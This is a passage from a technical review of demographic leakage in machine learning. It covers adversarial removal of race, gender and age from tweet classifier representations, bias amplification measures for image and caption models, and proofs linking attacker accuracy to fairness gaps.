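
A "gradient reversal layer" between the encoder and the adversary does this in a single training run. It passes the hidden state to the adversary unchanged. The gradient that comes back from the adversary describes how each of the 300 numbers should change to make the attribute easier to predict. The layer multiplies this gradient by −λ, so if raising a number would help the adversary, the encoder learns to lower it. Researchers still use the technique. *Evaluating and Mitigating Gender Bias in Pre-trained Embeddings for ML-based Recruitment* (2026) applies it to a model that scores job candidates, and *Mitigating Demographic Disparities in Explanation-Human Alignment via Rationale Regularization* (2026)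 applies it to a text classifier.

Elazar and Goldberg repeated their balanced experiments with an adversary. In the sentiment and race experiment, the adversary's accuracy soon fell to around 50% and stayed there, at 49.0% after 50 passes through the training data. This suggested that the hidden state no longer contained information about race. But when they froze the encoder and trained a new attacker of the same design on the same tweets, it reached 56.0% accuracy.

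| Task and attribute | Task accuracy before | Task accuracy after | Leakage before | Leakage after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment, race | 67.4 | 64.7 | 64.5 | 56.0 |
| Mention, race | 81.2 | 81.5 | 71.5 | 63.1 |
| Mention, gender | 77.5 | 75.6 | 60.1 | 58.5 |
| Mention, age | 74.7 | 72.5 | 59.4 | 57.3 |

Adversarial training removed more than half of the above-chance leakage in the first experiment but only about a sixth in the gender experiment. For sentiment and race, Elazar and Goldberg report a difference of 5.0 points between the adversary's 49.0% and the attacker's 56.0%, rather than 7, because they treat 49% as 51%, the accuracy the adversary would have if its answers were reversed. By the same measure, the adversary in the mention and race experiment was still about 4 points from chance, so it had not failed completely.

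An adversary's score measures only how well its weights at that moment predict dialect. Suppose two of the 300 numbers both indicate dialect and the adversary relies on the first. The encoder can reduce the adversary's accuracy to chance by scrambling that number, but a newly trained attacker can still predict dialect from the second. If the adversary then switches to the second number, the encoder can scramble that one and let the first indicate dialect again.

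Kumar and colleagues showed that adversarial training can fail even without such a chase. In their example, the representation is a single number computed from a person's profession and gender. One way of combining the two predicts profession perfectly and holds a gender adversary to 50% accuracy, yet the number still depends on gender. This combination also separates the professions by a wider margin than profession alone, so training leads to it. Their proof makes simplifying assumptions, including linear layers on top of a fixed encoder, but they also ran experiments, some on tweet mentions. On most of their datasets, adversarial training left about as much of the attribute in the representation as ordinary training did.

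Overfitting alone does not explain the leakage, because the information was still present in the tweets that the adversary had trained on. If the encoder and adversary had cleaned those tweets perfectly by memorising them, the attribute would have reappeared only in new tweets. Elazar and Goldberg tested this by training attackers on 90% of the training tweets and testing them on the remaining 10%. The attackers scored between 58.1% and 64.3%, whereas memorisation would have produced scores near 50%.

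They also applied the attacker for sentiment and race to 166,000 tweets not used in the adversarial training. Its accuracy was 59.7%, compared with 56.0% on the original test tweets. A developer who relied on the adversary's 49.0% accuracy would therefore have underestimated the leakage by a wider margin on the new tweets.

### Where the remaining information sits

An average of 56% can hide large differences between tweets. Elazar and Goldberg repeated the sentiment and race experiment ten times from different random starting points and trained an attacker each time. At least nine of the ten attackers agreed on 946 tweets, and they were right about 776 (82%) of them. The leakage is much more serious for the people who wrote those tweets than it is on average.

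Some of the tweets that the attackers consistently recognised contain dialect spellings or grammar, such as "Naw im cool" and "Going over Bae house". Others have no distinctive grammar, such as "I want to be tan again" and a complaint about Spanish homework. Words that occurred only in the consistently recognised tweets were significantly rarer in the training data than words that occurred only in tweets on which the attackers split evenly. Elazar and Goldberg suggest that these words appeared too rarely for the encoder to learn to neutralise them.

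Swapping the word vectors of an ordinary encoder and one trained against five adversaries showed which part of the encoder was responsible for the leakage. The ordinary recurrent network leaked race at 67.8% even with the adversarially trained encoder's word vectors. The adversarially trained network leaked race at 59.3% with the ordinary word vectors and 54.8% with its own. Most of the leakage therefore came from how the network combined the words.

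### Stronger adversaries

Elazar and Goldberg tried larger adversaries (500 to 8,000 hidden units, compared with 300 for the standard adversary), values of λ from 0.5 to 5, and several adversaries at once, each starting from different random weights. The table shows the lowest leakage from each approach.

| Adversary | Race, sentiment task | Gender, mention task | Age, mention task |
|---|---|---|---|
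| None | 64.5 | 60.1 | 59.4 |
| Standard | 56.0 | 58.5 | 57.3 |
| Best larger adversary | 56.2 | 55.4 | 54.3 |
| Best different λ | 56.8 | 54.9 | 53.2 |
| Best group of 2, 3 or 5 | 54.8 | 54.1 | 55.7 |

No approach was best for all three attributes, and stronger adversarial training did not reliably reduce leakage. An adversary with 5,000 units was among the better ones for gender, but for age it left leakage at 60.2%, higher than with no adversary. In the race experiment, λ = 3 raised leakage to 60.2%, and with λ = 5 the classifier never learned the sentiment task. Training with ten adversaries also prevented it from learning, and combining the approaches did not help.

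The small differences in the table deserve little weight. With 10,000 test tweets, sampling alone gives each accuracy a standard error of about half a percentage point, and each "best" figure is the lowest of several attempts. The difference between 50% and 54.8% is far too large to be sampling error, but the order of the methods could easily change in another run.

On the unbalanced sentiment data, the standard adversary reduced the leakage of race from 73.5% to 60.6%. Five adversaries brought it down to 58.6%, but also reduced sentiment accuracy from 79.5% to 71.5%. All the larger adversaries did worse than the standard one.

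Later studies found the same mismatch between adversary and attacker. In *Age Predictors Through the Lens of Generalization, Bias Mitigation, and Interpretability* (2026), the adversary's accuracy kept falling during training, but a simple classifier trained afterwards still recovered considerable information. Liu and colleagues used gradient reversal to hide patients' recorded race and found that the stopping point may also matter. A new nonlinear attacker scored 20.6% on the targeted vector after 1,200 training steps and 22.8% after 2,000, where chance was 20%. The error margins overlap, so the rise may be partly noise. They propose testing saved versions of the model with a separate attacker and keeping one that passes, rather than assuming that the last version reveals the least about race.

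### What zero leakage would guarantee

Elazar and Goldberg argue in an appendix that, on balanced data, a classifier with zero leakage satisfies demographic parity, equalised odds and equal opportunity. Zero leakage here means that the hidden state is statistically independent of the attribute, so that even the best possible attacker would do no better than guess. With A for the group and h for the hidden state:

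P(A = 1 | h) = P(A = 1) = 0.5 for every h

The proof of demographic parity is sound. If hidden states have the same distribution in both groups, then anything computed from them alone does too, including the predicted label Ŷ, so both groups get the positive label equally often.

A small extension shows what happens when leakage is low but not zero. Anyone can use the classifier itself as an attacker, by guessing group 1 for a positive label and group 0 for a negative one. With equally large groups, this guess has an accuracy of

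½ P(Ŷ = 1 | A = 1) + ½ P(Ŷ = 0 | A = 0) = ½ + ½ [P(Ŷ = 1 | A = 1) − P(Ŷ = 1 | A = 0)]

The demographic parity gap is at most twice the margin by which the best possible attacker's accuracy exceeds 50%. If that attacker reached 56%, the gap would be at most 12 percentage points. But a trained attacker may be less accurate than the best possible one, so a measured accuracy of 56% does not establish that limit.

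The earlier example refutes the proof of equalised odds, since its true and false positive rates are 90% and 10% in one group and 60% and 40% in the other. The argument for equal opportunity relies on equalised odds, so it fails too. Zero leakage on balanced data guarantees only demographic parity.

Equalised odds requires a harder test, in which the attacker also receives the true label. Among the truly positive people in the example, an attacker that guesses the first group for a positive prediction and the second for a negative one correctly identifies 90% of the first group and 40% of the second, or 65% overall. Among the truly negative people, the reverse guess is also right 65% of the time. Without the true label, the two patterns cancel out and the attacker scores 50%.

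*Mitigating Unwanted Biases with Adversarial Learning* (Zhang, Lemoine and Mitchell, 2018) proved that a classifier satisfies equalised odds if the best adversary given its output and the true label gains nothing from the output. *Towards Equal Opportunity Fairness through Adversarial Learning* (Han, Baldwin and Cohn, 2022) applied the idea to hidden states by giving the adversary the true class as an additional input.

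Even the guarantee of demographic parity holds only for data like the test data. Suppose the hidden state contains only a tweet's sentiment. On balanced tweets, no attacker can predict gender from it. On another platform, 80% of women's tweets and 20% of men's might be positive. A perfect sentiment classifier using the same encoder would label tweets positive at those rates, so the parity gap would be 60 points.

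Lechner, Ben-David and colleagues (2021) proved in *Impossibility results for fair representations* that this problem is general. No representation can guarantee demographic parity for every mix of people unless it allows only classifiers that give everyone the same answer. They also proved that a representation cannot guarantee equalised odds unless its design takes the task's true labels into account.

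### Race or dialect

The leakage figures for race depend on a label that nobody checked with the people who wrote the tweets. Blodgett, Green and O'Connor (2016), in *Demographic Dialectal Variation in Social Media*, created the label to study African American English. They took geotagged tweets from 2013 and looked up the racial composition of the surrounding census area, which typically has 600 to 3,000 residents. They then averaged these figures over each user's tweets to get what they call a "rough proxy" for the demographics of the user and the neighbourhood.

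A statistical model then combined location with wording. It learned one vocabulary for each of four demographic categories and treated every tweet as a mixture of them. The mixture tends to resemble the demographics of the author's neighbourhood, but the tweet's words can outweigh location. If someone in a mostly Black neighbourhood writes a tweet without words typical of African American English, the model may not assign the tweet to that category. Spellings such as "iont" for "I don't" and "talmbout" for "talking about" were more than 800 times as likely in the African American vocabulary as outside it.

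Elazar and Goldberg kept only tweets whose label had a probability above 80%, and they acknowledge that the resulting data are an extreme case in which language strongly predicts the attribute. The label is based partly on the same words that the classifier reads. A high attacker score therefore shows that the hidden state contains information about dialect, but not how accurately race can be recovered from it. Blodgett and colleagues point out that not all African Americans speak African American English, and that some of its speakers are not African American. An attacker could misclassify a Black author who writes in standard English without lowering its score on these data.

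Dialect is still a serious fairness issue, since abuse classifiers can penalise people for writing in African American English. The difference between dialect and race matters more for privacy, because an attacker with 83.9% accuracy on these dialect-based labels might do much worse at identifying the race of Twitter users in general.

### Do the attackers work on new samples?

The gender and age labels describe only 436 real people. In *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes Revisited*, Barrett, Kementchedjhieva, Elazar and colleagues (2019) asked whether the attackers had learned anything that holds beyond this sample. A phrase such as "as a mother" indicates gender in almost any text, whereas other cues work only in one collection of texts or match the attribute by coincidence.

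They re-ran the mention experiments for gender and age, but not the experiments on race. They tested the attackers on 10,000 held-out tweets whose authors did not appear in the training data, and on texts from other sources, including tweets by 100 users they had newly labelled for gender. The table gives the attackers' accuracy, with chance at 50%.

| Test texts | Gender, no adversary | Gender, adversary | Age, no adversary | Age, adversary |
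|---|---|---|---|---|
| PAN16, other authors | 56.79 | 53.74 | 67.86 | 53.45 |
| 100 new Twitter users | 50.92 | 52.57 | – | – |
| Crowdflower tweets | 51.63 | 50.74 | – | – |
| Blogs | 50.85 | 49.95 | 50.63 | 55.12 |
| Hotel reviews | 50.44 | 49.28 | 51.03 | 50.26 |
| Other social media | 50.34 | 48.34 | 50.32 | 50.16 |

Outside PAN16, almost all scores are close to 50%, even for classifiers trained without an adversary. The main exception is age on blogs, at 55.12%. Barrett and colleagues conclude that the attackers relied on patterns specific to the original sample, and that the leakage would not bias the classifier's decisions on new samples.

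Their closer look at the tweets supports the first conclusion. After adversarial training, many of the tweets that the attackers most confidently and correctly assigned to men were about blogging advice, freelance writing jobs and search-engine marketing. Those topics may separate men from women among Twitter users with LinkedIn profiles, but there is little reason to expect that elsewhere. When 28 volunteers rated the writers' gender from the most confidently classified tweets, their average ratings for men and women did not differ significantly.

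However, the attackers still beat chance on authors absent from their training data (first row of the table), so they had not merely memorised individual people. When Barrett and colleagues randomly shuffled the labels, scores were about 50%. Some signal therefore distinguished the groups throughout PAN16, although it did not carry over to other collections.

The conclusion about biased decisions goes further than the evidence. Barrett and colleagues trained their attackers on PAN16 and then applied them to other texts. An attacker may fail there because the hidden states contain no information about gender, or because they encode it through different cues. Training a new attacker on labelled texts from the new source would show which explanation is right. It would also test privacy more realistically if someone trying to identify authors has some labelled examples from the same platform.

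The 59.7% that Elazar and Goldberg measured on unseen tweets does not contradict these results, because it concerns race and sentiment, which Barrett and colleagues did not retest. The tweets came from a collection with 2.8 million users, so recognising individual users would have helped the attacker very little. But the unseen tweets came from the same collection as the training tweets, and the same model had inferred their race labels from their wording. The result rules out coincidences in the original test set, but it does not show how well the attacker would do on tweets from another year or with self-reported race labels.

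After the replication, the evidence that gender and age leakage would matter outside PAN16 is much weaker. The finding about adversarial training still holds, because it comes from comparing an adversary and an attacker on the same tweets. Barrett and colleagues describe their results as separate from the original paper's main point, that adversarial training does not always remove the attribute.

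## Predicting gender from true labels and from a model's predictions in image recognition

Elazar and Goldberg tested their attackers on balanced data, but most datasets aren't balanced. In a collection of photographs where women do most of the cooking, a model that recognises cooking perfectly also reveals gender, and an attacker's score alone doesn't show how much the model adds to what the true labels already reveal. In *Balanced Datasets Are Not Enough*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues used the attacker from the tweet study twice, once on the true labels and once on a model's outputs. They worked with images, but their definitions apply unchanged to text.

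### Two attackers

The photographs come from two collections, imSitu and COCO. Each imSitu picture shows a person doing one of 211 activities, such as cooking or repairing. COCO pictures show everyday scenes, and each can have several labels from a set of 80 kinds of object. Wang and colleagues took the gender labels from imSitu's annotations of who performs the action and from COCO's captions. They trained ResNet-50, a standard image network, to predict activities in imSitu and objects in COCO, but not gender.

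Let Y be an image's true labels, Ŷ the model's output, and g the gender of the person shown. One attacker, f, learns to predict g from Y, and a separate attacker, f′, learns to predict g from Ŷ. Both are trained and tested on equal numbers of men and women, so chance accuracy is 50%.

dataset leakage: λ_D = share of held-out images with f(Y) = g

model leakage: λ_M = share of held-out images with f′(Ŷ) = g

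Dataset leakage was 68.26% for imSitu and 67.72% for COCO. With a single verb per image, as in imSitu, the best possible attacker is just a lookup table that gives the more common gender for each verb. Its accuracy is

λ_D = ½ + ¼ Σ |P(y | man) − P(y | woman)|, summed over all verbs y

If the trained attacker came close to this, the sum is about 0.73, which means that more than a third of the men's pictures would need a different verb for men and women to have the same mix of activities.

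### Matching the model's mistakes

Even mistakes unrelated to gender weaken the link between a model's predictions and gender. Suppose half the images show cooking, and women appear in 80% of those and 20% of the rest. An attacker who guesses gender from the true labels is right 80% of the time. If a model gets a random 25% of the labels wrong, the attacker's accuracy using its predictions drops to 0.75 × 0.8 + 0.25 × 0.2 = 65%. With another model that has the same error rate, the attacker might be right 75% of the time. That model would look less revealing than the true labels, although it leaks ten points more than it would if its mistakes were random.

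Wang and colleagues therefore flipped true labels at random until the corrupted labels were as inaccurate as the model, then measured how well an attacker could predict gender from them. They matched the two on F1, the harmonic mean of precision and the true positive rate. With a for the F1 score, amplification is

Δ = λ_M(a) − λ_D(a)

Here λ_D(a) is the leakage of the corrupted labels. A positive Δ means that the model reveals more about gender than an equally accurate model that made its mistakes at random.

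Much of the reported amplification depends on this correction. In COCO, model leakage is 70.46%, which is 2.7 points higher than leakage from the uncorrupted labels (67.72%) and 9.9 points higher than leakage from the corrupted labels (60.53%). In imSitu, the correction raises the difference from 8.7 points to 20.5.

### Balanced labels, unbalanced pictures

Wang and colleagues then removed images until, for every label, the ratio of the more common gender to the less common one was within a set limit. They could balance imSitu exactly. COCO was harder because removing a picture changes the count for every object in it, and they stopped at a ratio of 1.08.

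| Training data | Dataset leakage (%) | Model leakage (%) | Leakage of corrupted labels (%) | Amplification (points) | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| imSitu, original | 68.26 | 76.93 | 56.46 | 20.47 | 40.11 |
| imSitu, ratio up to 2 | 68.15 | 75.46 | 55.74 | 19.72 | 36.41 |
| imSitu, balanced | 53.99 | 74.83 | 53.20 | 21.63 | 33.94 |
| COCO, original | 67.72 | 70.46 | 60.53 | 9.93 | 53.75 |
| COCO, ratio up to 2 | 56.77 | 64.45 | 54.72 | 9.73 | 51.95 |
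| COCO, balanced | 53.15 | 63.22 | 52.85 | 10.37 | 42.89 |

Balancing imSitu lowered dataset leakage by 14 points but model leakage by only 2. In COCO, model leakage fell by 7 points, but the leakage of the corrupted labels fell by about as much, so amplification stayed near 10. Balancing also shrank COCO from 22,826 training images to 6,156, and F1 dropped by almost 11 points.

The dataset leakage of 68.15% in the second row looks too high. If no verb has more than twice as many pictures of one gender as of the other, an attacker can be right at most two-thirds of the time on such data. The figure is probably higher because Wang and colleagues tested on the original test images, which they hadn't rebalanced. Trimming a verb to a ratio of two doesn't change which gender is more common, so the lookup table and its score stay the same. The majority disappears only when the genders are exactly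 balanced. The 53.99% therefore means that an attacker can't learn the association from the balanced training labels, though the test images may still contain it.

Wang and colleagues attribute the persistent leakage to unlabelled features. Suppose a dataset shows equal numbers of men and women cooking, but children often appear in the cooking pictures. A model may learn to associate children with cooking. If children appear more often with women than with men across the whole dataset, the model will then predict cooking too often for women. Balancing how often children appear with each gender would require labelling the children first.

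Their experiments with edited images partly support this. When they blacked out the box around each person in COCO, model leakage fell from 70.46% to 64.00%, still 5.3 points above the leakage from corrupted labels of the same quality. Blacking out only the faces reduced it only to 69.53%. So the model picks up some gender cues from the surroundings, beyond what the object labels account for.

Romiti, Inskip and colleagues (2022), in *RealPatch*, tested the explanation more directly by balancing the content of the pictures. They matched training images in imSitu with images of the other gender that another network represented similarly, and built a new training set from the pairs. Model leakage fell from 76.79% to 68.76%, compared with 74.83% when balancing only the labels, and the model lost less accuracy. Unlabelled features therefore seem to matter. But 68.76% is still far above chance,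 and the man or woman is still visible to the network in each matched picture.

Adversarial training worked better here than in the tweet classifiers, where it left dialect information behind. Applying it to the network's last convolutional layer cut model leakage in imSitu from 76.93% to 62.65% and amplification from 20.47 to 6.63 points, while F1 fell by 2.3 points.

### Logits against labels

Wang and colleagues gave the first attacker binary labels and the second one logits, which can reveal gender even when the predicted labels don't.

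With this set-up, even a perfect classifier could show amplification. Its predicted labels would match the true labels and leak exactly as much, but its logits could leak more. The 21 points in balanced imSitu therefore combine the gender information in the model's decisions with the information in scores that may never change a decision, and the experiment doesn't show how large each part is.

A like-for-like test would give the second attacker the predicted label instead of the logits. This is simple in imSitu, where the label is the verb with the highest score. COCO requires a threshold above which an object counts as present, and the choice of threshold can matter a great deal. Wang and Russakovsky (2021), in *Directional Bias Amplification*, re-examined a COCO model that predicted "man" for 75.6% of images when the true share was 71.2%. Adjusting the threshold to match the true share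 lowered an older measure of amplification, based on how often labels occur together, from 0.040 to 0.001. A fair test would set each object's threshold so that the model predicts the object as often as it occurs.

A second problem is that the baseline's mistakes are random, whereas a real model is more likely to confuse cooking with stirring than with welding. If similar activities have a similar gender mix, the model's mistakes preserve more information about gender than random flips do, and it appears to amplify bias even if it makes the same mistakes for men and women. A fairer baseline would corrupt the true labels using the model's own confusion rates, averaged over both genders. If predicted labels still leaked more than this baseline, the model would have to err differently for men and women with the same true label, which violates equalised odds. This objection matters little on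 balanced data, where the labels have almost no association with gender, but the objection about logits still applies.

The attackers also add some uncertainty. Wang and colleagues note that measured leakage is only a lower bound. Amplification is the difference between two lower bounds, so it could be too high or too low. Depending on the attacker's size and training data, model leakage in COCO ranged from 68.54% to 71.03%, a spread equal to a quarter of the reported amplification.

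Tokas, Nair and Kerner (2024), in *DPA*, computed the same kind of amplification for other networks on balanced versions of both datasets and found almost none. They scored attackers by 1 divided by the cross-entropy loss, so their values aren't percentage points and can be compared with them only roughly. If an attacker's confidence is the same for every image and matches its accuracy, amplification of 10.37 points in balanced COCO would be about 0.07 on their scale, and 21.63 points in balanced imSitu would be about 0.33. They measured 0.0006 and 0.0012 for two networks on unmasked COCO images, and no value in imSitu reached 0.0001.

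Using predicted labels instead of logits could explain this discrepancy. *Leakage Module*, the documentation of a software package for both kinds of measure, lists an option to apply a threshold to the predictions, which is on by default. But the networks and the attackers also differed, so testing this explanation would require rerunning the original experiment with both kinds of input.

### Which way the bias runs

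A model may predict cooking because a picture shows a woman, or predict a woman because the picture shows cooking. Wang and Russakovsky call the first attribute-to-task amplification and the second task-to-attribute amplification, and a single amplification number doesn't distinguish them. In their example, the COCO model predicted both gender and objects. Men appeared in 70% of the pictures with keyboards, but the model predicted a man in 83% of the pictures where it predicted a keyboard. The increase came from the gender predictions, since the model predicted keyboards too rarely in pictures of men but predicted "man" in 78% of the pictures with keyboards. Adding pictures of women without keyboards would do little to correct the gender predictions.

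Tokas and colleagues built directional predictability amplification (DPA), an attacker-based measure that separates the two directions. Let A be the true attribute, T the true task label, and Â and T̂ the model's predictions of them. Q(x → y) is the performance of an attacker that predicts y from x.

attribute to task: Ψ_D = Q(A → T), Ψ_M = Q(A → T̂)

task to attribute: Ψ_D = Q(T → A), Ψ_M = Q(T → Â)

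DPA = (Ψ_M − Ψ_D) / (Ψ_M + Ψ_D)

They also corrupt the true labels first to match the model's accuracy. The attacker starts from a true value in both directions, whereas Wang and colleagues' attacker starts from the model's output. The second direction requires a model that predicts the attribute, so it doesn't apply to sentiment or occupation classifiers that don't output gender.

Dividing by the sum keeps DPA between −1 and 1 and gives more weight to an increase from a low starting point. Tokas and colleagues compare a rise from 0 to 0.05, which gives a DPA of 1, with one from 0.90 to 0.95. They report about 0.06 for the second, which is the increase divided by 0.90, but their formula gives 0.027. The difference between low and high starting points is much smaller if Q is accuracy and the attacker predicts one of two equally common genders, because guessing already gives an accuracy of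 0.5. A rise from 0.50 to 0.55 then gives a DPA of 0.048, and DPA can't exceed 0.33.

To test the direction, they covered more and more of the person in COCO pictures, which forced a network to infer gender from the background. DPA for task to attribute rose from −0.015 to 0.809 on unbalanced data and from 0.023 to 0.104 on balanced data. The older leakage measure showed no such trend, but it wasn't designed to detect changes in how a network predicts gender, because it uses only the object predictions. A better test of the other direction used nine networks trained on imSitu. On balanced data, DPA ranked them in the same order as a separate estimate of how strongly gender influenced their activity predictions. On unbalanced data, the two rankings differed only in the order of two adjacent networks.

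They also claim that DPA depends less on the choice of attacker. On imSitu, they varied the attacker's width from 5 to 40 units and found that the plain difference fluctuated widely while the normalised version stayed stable. Some of this stability is expected, because a better attacker raises both the difference and the sum. But dividing by the sum also shrinks the numbers, so a fair comparison should measure variation relative to the size of each score.

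DPA can wrongly indicate bias when classes are unequal in size. Tokas and colleagues give the example of 200 men and 100 women who apply for a job, of whom 50 men and 25 women are hired. Both groups are hired at a rate of 25%, yet DPA indicates bias. An attacker that always predicts "rejected" is right 75% of the time without using gender, and the formula doesn't subtract this chance level. Tokas and colleagues recommend a different measure for such data.

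Extending the example shows that DPA can misleadingly indicate amplification even when a model treats men and women identically. Suppose a model hires 20 of those men and 10 of those women. Each group then has a 10% chance of being hired, and the model agrees with 85% of the true decisions. Flipping a random 15% of the true decisions leaves 67.5% rejections, while the model rejects 90%. With accuracy as Q, DPA is (0.900 − 0.675) / (0.900 + 0.675) = 0.14, which counts as amplification.

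### Leakage in generated captions

In image captioning, the model's output is text. Hirota, Nakashima and Garcia (2022), in *Quantifying Societal Bias Amplification in Image Captioning*, asked whether captions written by a model reveal more about a person's gender or race than captions written by people. To compute their measure, LIC (Leakage in Captioning), they replace words such as "woman" and "he" with a neutral marker and train an attacker to predict gender from the remaining words. They do the same with human captions of the same images and subtract the human-caption score from the model-caption score. Each correct answer counts in proportion to the attacker's confidence, so an attacker that guesses with 50% confidence scores 25, not 50.

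Both attackers take sentences as input, which avoids the mismatch between logits and labels. But people use more varied words than models do, so Hirota and colleagues even out the vocabularies by replacing every word the model never uses with an unknown-word marker. This can remove real information and make the human captions look less biased than they are. For example, if a model never uses "tire" or "diaper", "changing a tire" and "changing a diaper" become the same phrase.

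Nair, Tokas and Kerner (2025), who give this example in *A Woman with a Knife or A Knife with a Woman?*, replaced such words with the closest word the model does use, for instance "wheel" for "tire". Averaged over 13 captioning models, the human captions' score rose from 0.669 to 0.697 or 0.711, depending on the word vectors. If the model captions' score stays the same, amplification falls by 3 to 4 points.

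*Reproducibility Study of "Quantifying Societal Bias Amplification in Image Captioning"* reran the original code and confirmed its main findings. All the models amplified gender and racial bias. NIC+Equalizer, a version of the NIC model modified to reduce gender bias, amplified it more than plain NIC did. An added test on age found amplification in only some of the models.

The study also supported the claim that LIC is robust to the choice of sentence encoder, the part of the attacker that turns a caption into numbers. Nair and colleagues disagree. They calculated each captioning model's scores with six encoders and divided the standard deviation by the mean. For gender, this ratio was 0.85 for the steadiest model and 32.52 for the least steady, Oscar. Six scores with the same sign can't produce a ratio above about 2.4, so Oscar's captions must have appeared to amplify bias with some encoders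 and not with others. A ratio this large also means the average was close to zero, where small changes can flip the sign. For their own measure, a directional version of LIC, the ratio stayed below 0.9 for every model.

By that measure, NIC+Equalizer was slightly less prone than NIC to infer gender from objects, scoring 25.5 against 27.4 on a scale from −100 to 100. In the other direction, from gender to objects, both models' captions were less biased than the human ones, but NIC+Equalizer scored only −8.9, compared with −43.7 for NIC. Adding Equalizer improved the gender predictions a little, but most of the harm appeared in the rest of the caption.

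Nair and colleagues also showed that measures that count only genders and objects can miss bias in the rest of a caption. They selected human captions in which men and women appeared equally often with each of three objects, but with different verbs. Such measures found no bias in these captions. In the most skewed set, 45 of 50 captions of men with a bed used a form of "lay", compared with 5 of 50 captions of women, so an attacker could have guessed gender from the verb alone 90% of the time.

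## Hidden-state and output leakage compared on tweet sentiment

Elazar and Goldberg measured leakage from hidden states, and the image study by Wang, Zhao and colleagues measured it from a model's outputs. Han and colleagues measured both on the same tweet classifiers, along with the gaps in error rates between dialects. After adversarial training, the classifiers' hidden states leaked almost as much as before, while the outputs leaked much less.

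### The skewed tweets and the attackers

The tweets come from the same dialect-labelled collection that Elazar and Goldberg used, and the task is again to predict whether a tweet is happy or sad. Han and colleagues skewed the training tweets so that dialect predicts sentiment:

| Share of training tweets | Happy | Sad |
|---|---|---|
| African American English (AAE) | 40% | 10% |
| Standard American English (SAE) | 10% | 40% |

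A classifier that learns to treat AAE as a sign of happiness would be right 80% of the time on these tweets. On the test tweets, where each of the four combinations makes up a quarter, that rule does no better than chance. A perfect classifier would have no gap of any kind on the test data, so any gap there comes from the classifier's mistakes.

Every classifier starts from DeepMoji, the emoji-predicting encoder, which turns a tweet into 2,304 numbers. Han and colleagues froze DeepMoji and trained three layers on top of it. The first two produce a hidden state of 300 numbers, and the third, a linear layer, computes the logits. Han and colleagues compared ordinary training with several ways of reducing bias. Iterative nullspace projection (INLP) removes linearly decodable dialect information from the hidden states after training. The other methods were forms of adversarial training with one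 or three adversaries.

Adversaries that differ only in their starting weights tend to learn the same thing, so three are little better than one. Han and colleagues therefore added a penalty that grows when two adversaries' internal vectors overlap, so that each would detect dialect differently. They call this version a differentiated ensemble.

The attackers are linear support vector classifiers, which separate the two dialects with a flat boundary. One takes the hidden state as input and the other takes the logits, and chance is 50% for both. Han and colleagues don't state which tweets they trained the attackers on. Shen and colleagues, whose follow-up study shares three authors and uses the same data, trained theirs on the skewed tweets. An attacker trained that way can learn to infer dialect from sentiment. That inference fails on the balanced test tweets, so the attacker's score may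 understate the leakage.

### What adversarial training changed

The table gives averages over ten runs. Accuracy and leakage are in percent, and the gaps are in points. The true negative rate (TNR) is the true positive rate (TPR) of the other sentiment class.

| Model | Accuracy | TPR gap | TNR gap | Hidden-state leakage | Logit leakage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepMoji, no further training | 61.44 | 0.52 | 17.97 | 92.07 | 86.93 |
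| Standard training | 71.59 | 31.81 | 48.41 | 85.56 | 70.09 |
| INLP | 68.54 | 25.13 | 40.70 | 66.64 | 66.19 |
| One adversary | 74.25 | 13.01 | 28.55 | 84.33 | 61.48 |
| Three adversaries | 74.08 | 12.04 | 31.76 | 85.31 | 63.23 |
| Differentiated ensemble | 74.52 | 8.42 | 24.74 | 84.52 | 61.09 |

A single adversary lowered hidden-state leakage by 1.2 points and logit leakage by 8.6. It also cut the TPR gap by more than half and the TNR gap by about 40%. Accuracy went up, as one would expect if the classifier relied less on a shortcut that doesn't work on the test tweets.

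INLP had the lowest hidden-state leakage of the debiasing methods, at 66.64%. But it left larger gaps than any of the adversarial methods, and it was the only debiasing method that reduced accuracy.

Han and colleagues attribute the persistent hidden-state leakage partly to the frozen encoder, and suggest that DeepMoji itself would have to be trained against the adversary. Shen and colleagues' results count against this explanation. They also froze DeepMoji and put two trainable layers of the same size on top, but used contrastive training, which rewards similar hidden states for tweets with the same sentiment and penalises similar hidden states for tweets in the same dialect. Hidden-state leakage fell to 55.75% and logit leakage to 55.32%, with an accuracy of 75.84%. Two trainable layers are therefore enough to remove most of the information a linear attacker can use. Shen and colleagues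 acknowledge that they designed the method for linear attackers, so a nonlinear one might still find more.

Another possible explanation is that Han and colleagues tuned the adversary's weight for accuracy and small gaps, not for low leakage. Raising the weight from 0.01 to about 1 steadily narrowed the gaps and raised accuracy for both dialects, but weights above about 16 made the classifier more biased again.

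### The best possible attacker

The relation between leakage and gaps is easiest to see for an attacker that makes the best possible use of what it sees. Suppose the two groups are equally large, and let x be the attacker's input, which can be a hidden state, a set of logits or a predicted label. Whatever its design, an attacker guesses group 1 for some set S of inputs and group 0 for the rest. Write P₁(S) and P₀(S) for the shares of each group whose input falls in S. Then

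accuracy = ½ P₁(S) + ½ [1 − P₀(S)] = ½ + ½ [P₁(S) − P₀(S)]

The attacker does best if S contains exactly those inputs that are more common in group 1. The difference P₁(S) − P₀(S) then reaches its maximum, which is called the total variation distance between the two groups' distributions:

TV = ½ Σ |P₁(x) − P₀(x)|, summed over all inputs x

best attacker's accuracy = ½ + ½ TV

The distance is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they don't overlap. The lookup table that guesses gender from a picture's verb is a special case.

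A sentiment classifier also picks out a set of hidden states, those it labels happy, so its demographic parity gap can't exceed the total variation distance. In *Learning Adversarially Fair and Transferable Representations*, Madras, Creager and colleagues (2018) proved this limit for every classifier built on the hidden state. *Fair Representation Learning with Controllable High Confidence Guarantees via Adversarial Inference* (2025) uses the result to define its optimal adversary as the classifier with the largest parity gap.

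If the attacker sees only a binary predicted label, its only useful options are to copy the label or reverse it. As Aalmoes, Duddu and Boutet (2022), in *On the Alignment of Group Fairness with Attribute Privacy*, proved, the better of the two gives

label leakage = ½ (1 + demographic parity gap)

They measured balanced accuracy, the average of the shares correctly identified in each group, so their result also holds for groups of unequal size.

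The last step is to compare inputs. Since the logits and the label add no information to the hidden state, processing can't increase the distance between the groups, as Zhao and Gordon (2019), in *Inherent Tradeoffs in Learning Fair Representations*, state for the step from hidden state to prediction. With the best attacker at each stage,

parity gap = 2 × label leakage − 1 ≤ 2 × logit leakage − 1 ≤ 2 × hidden-state leakage − 1

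These are upper limits on the parity gap, so a classifier with high hidden-state leakage does not necessarily have a large gap.

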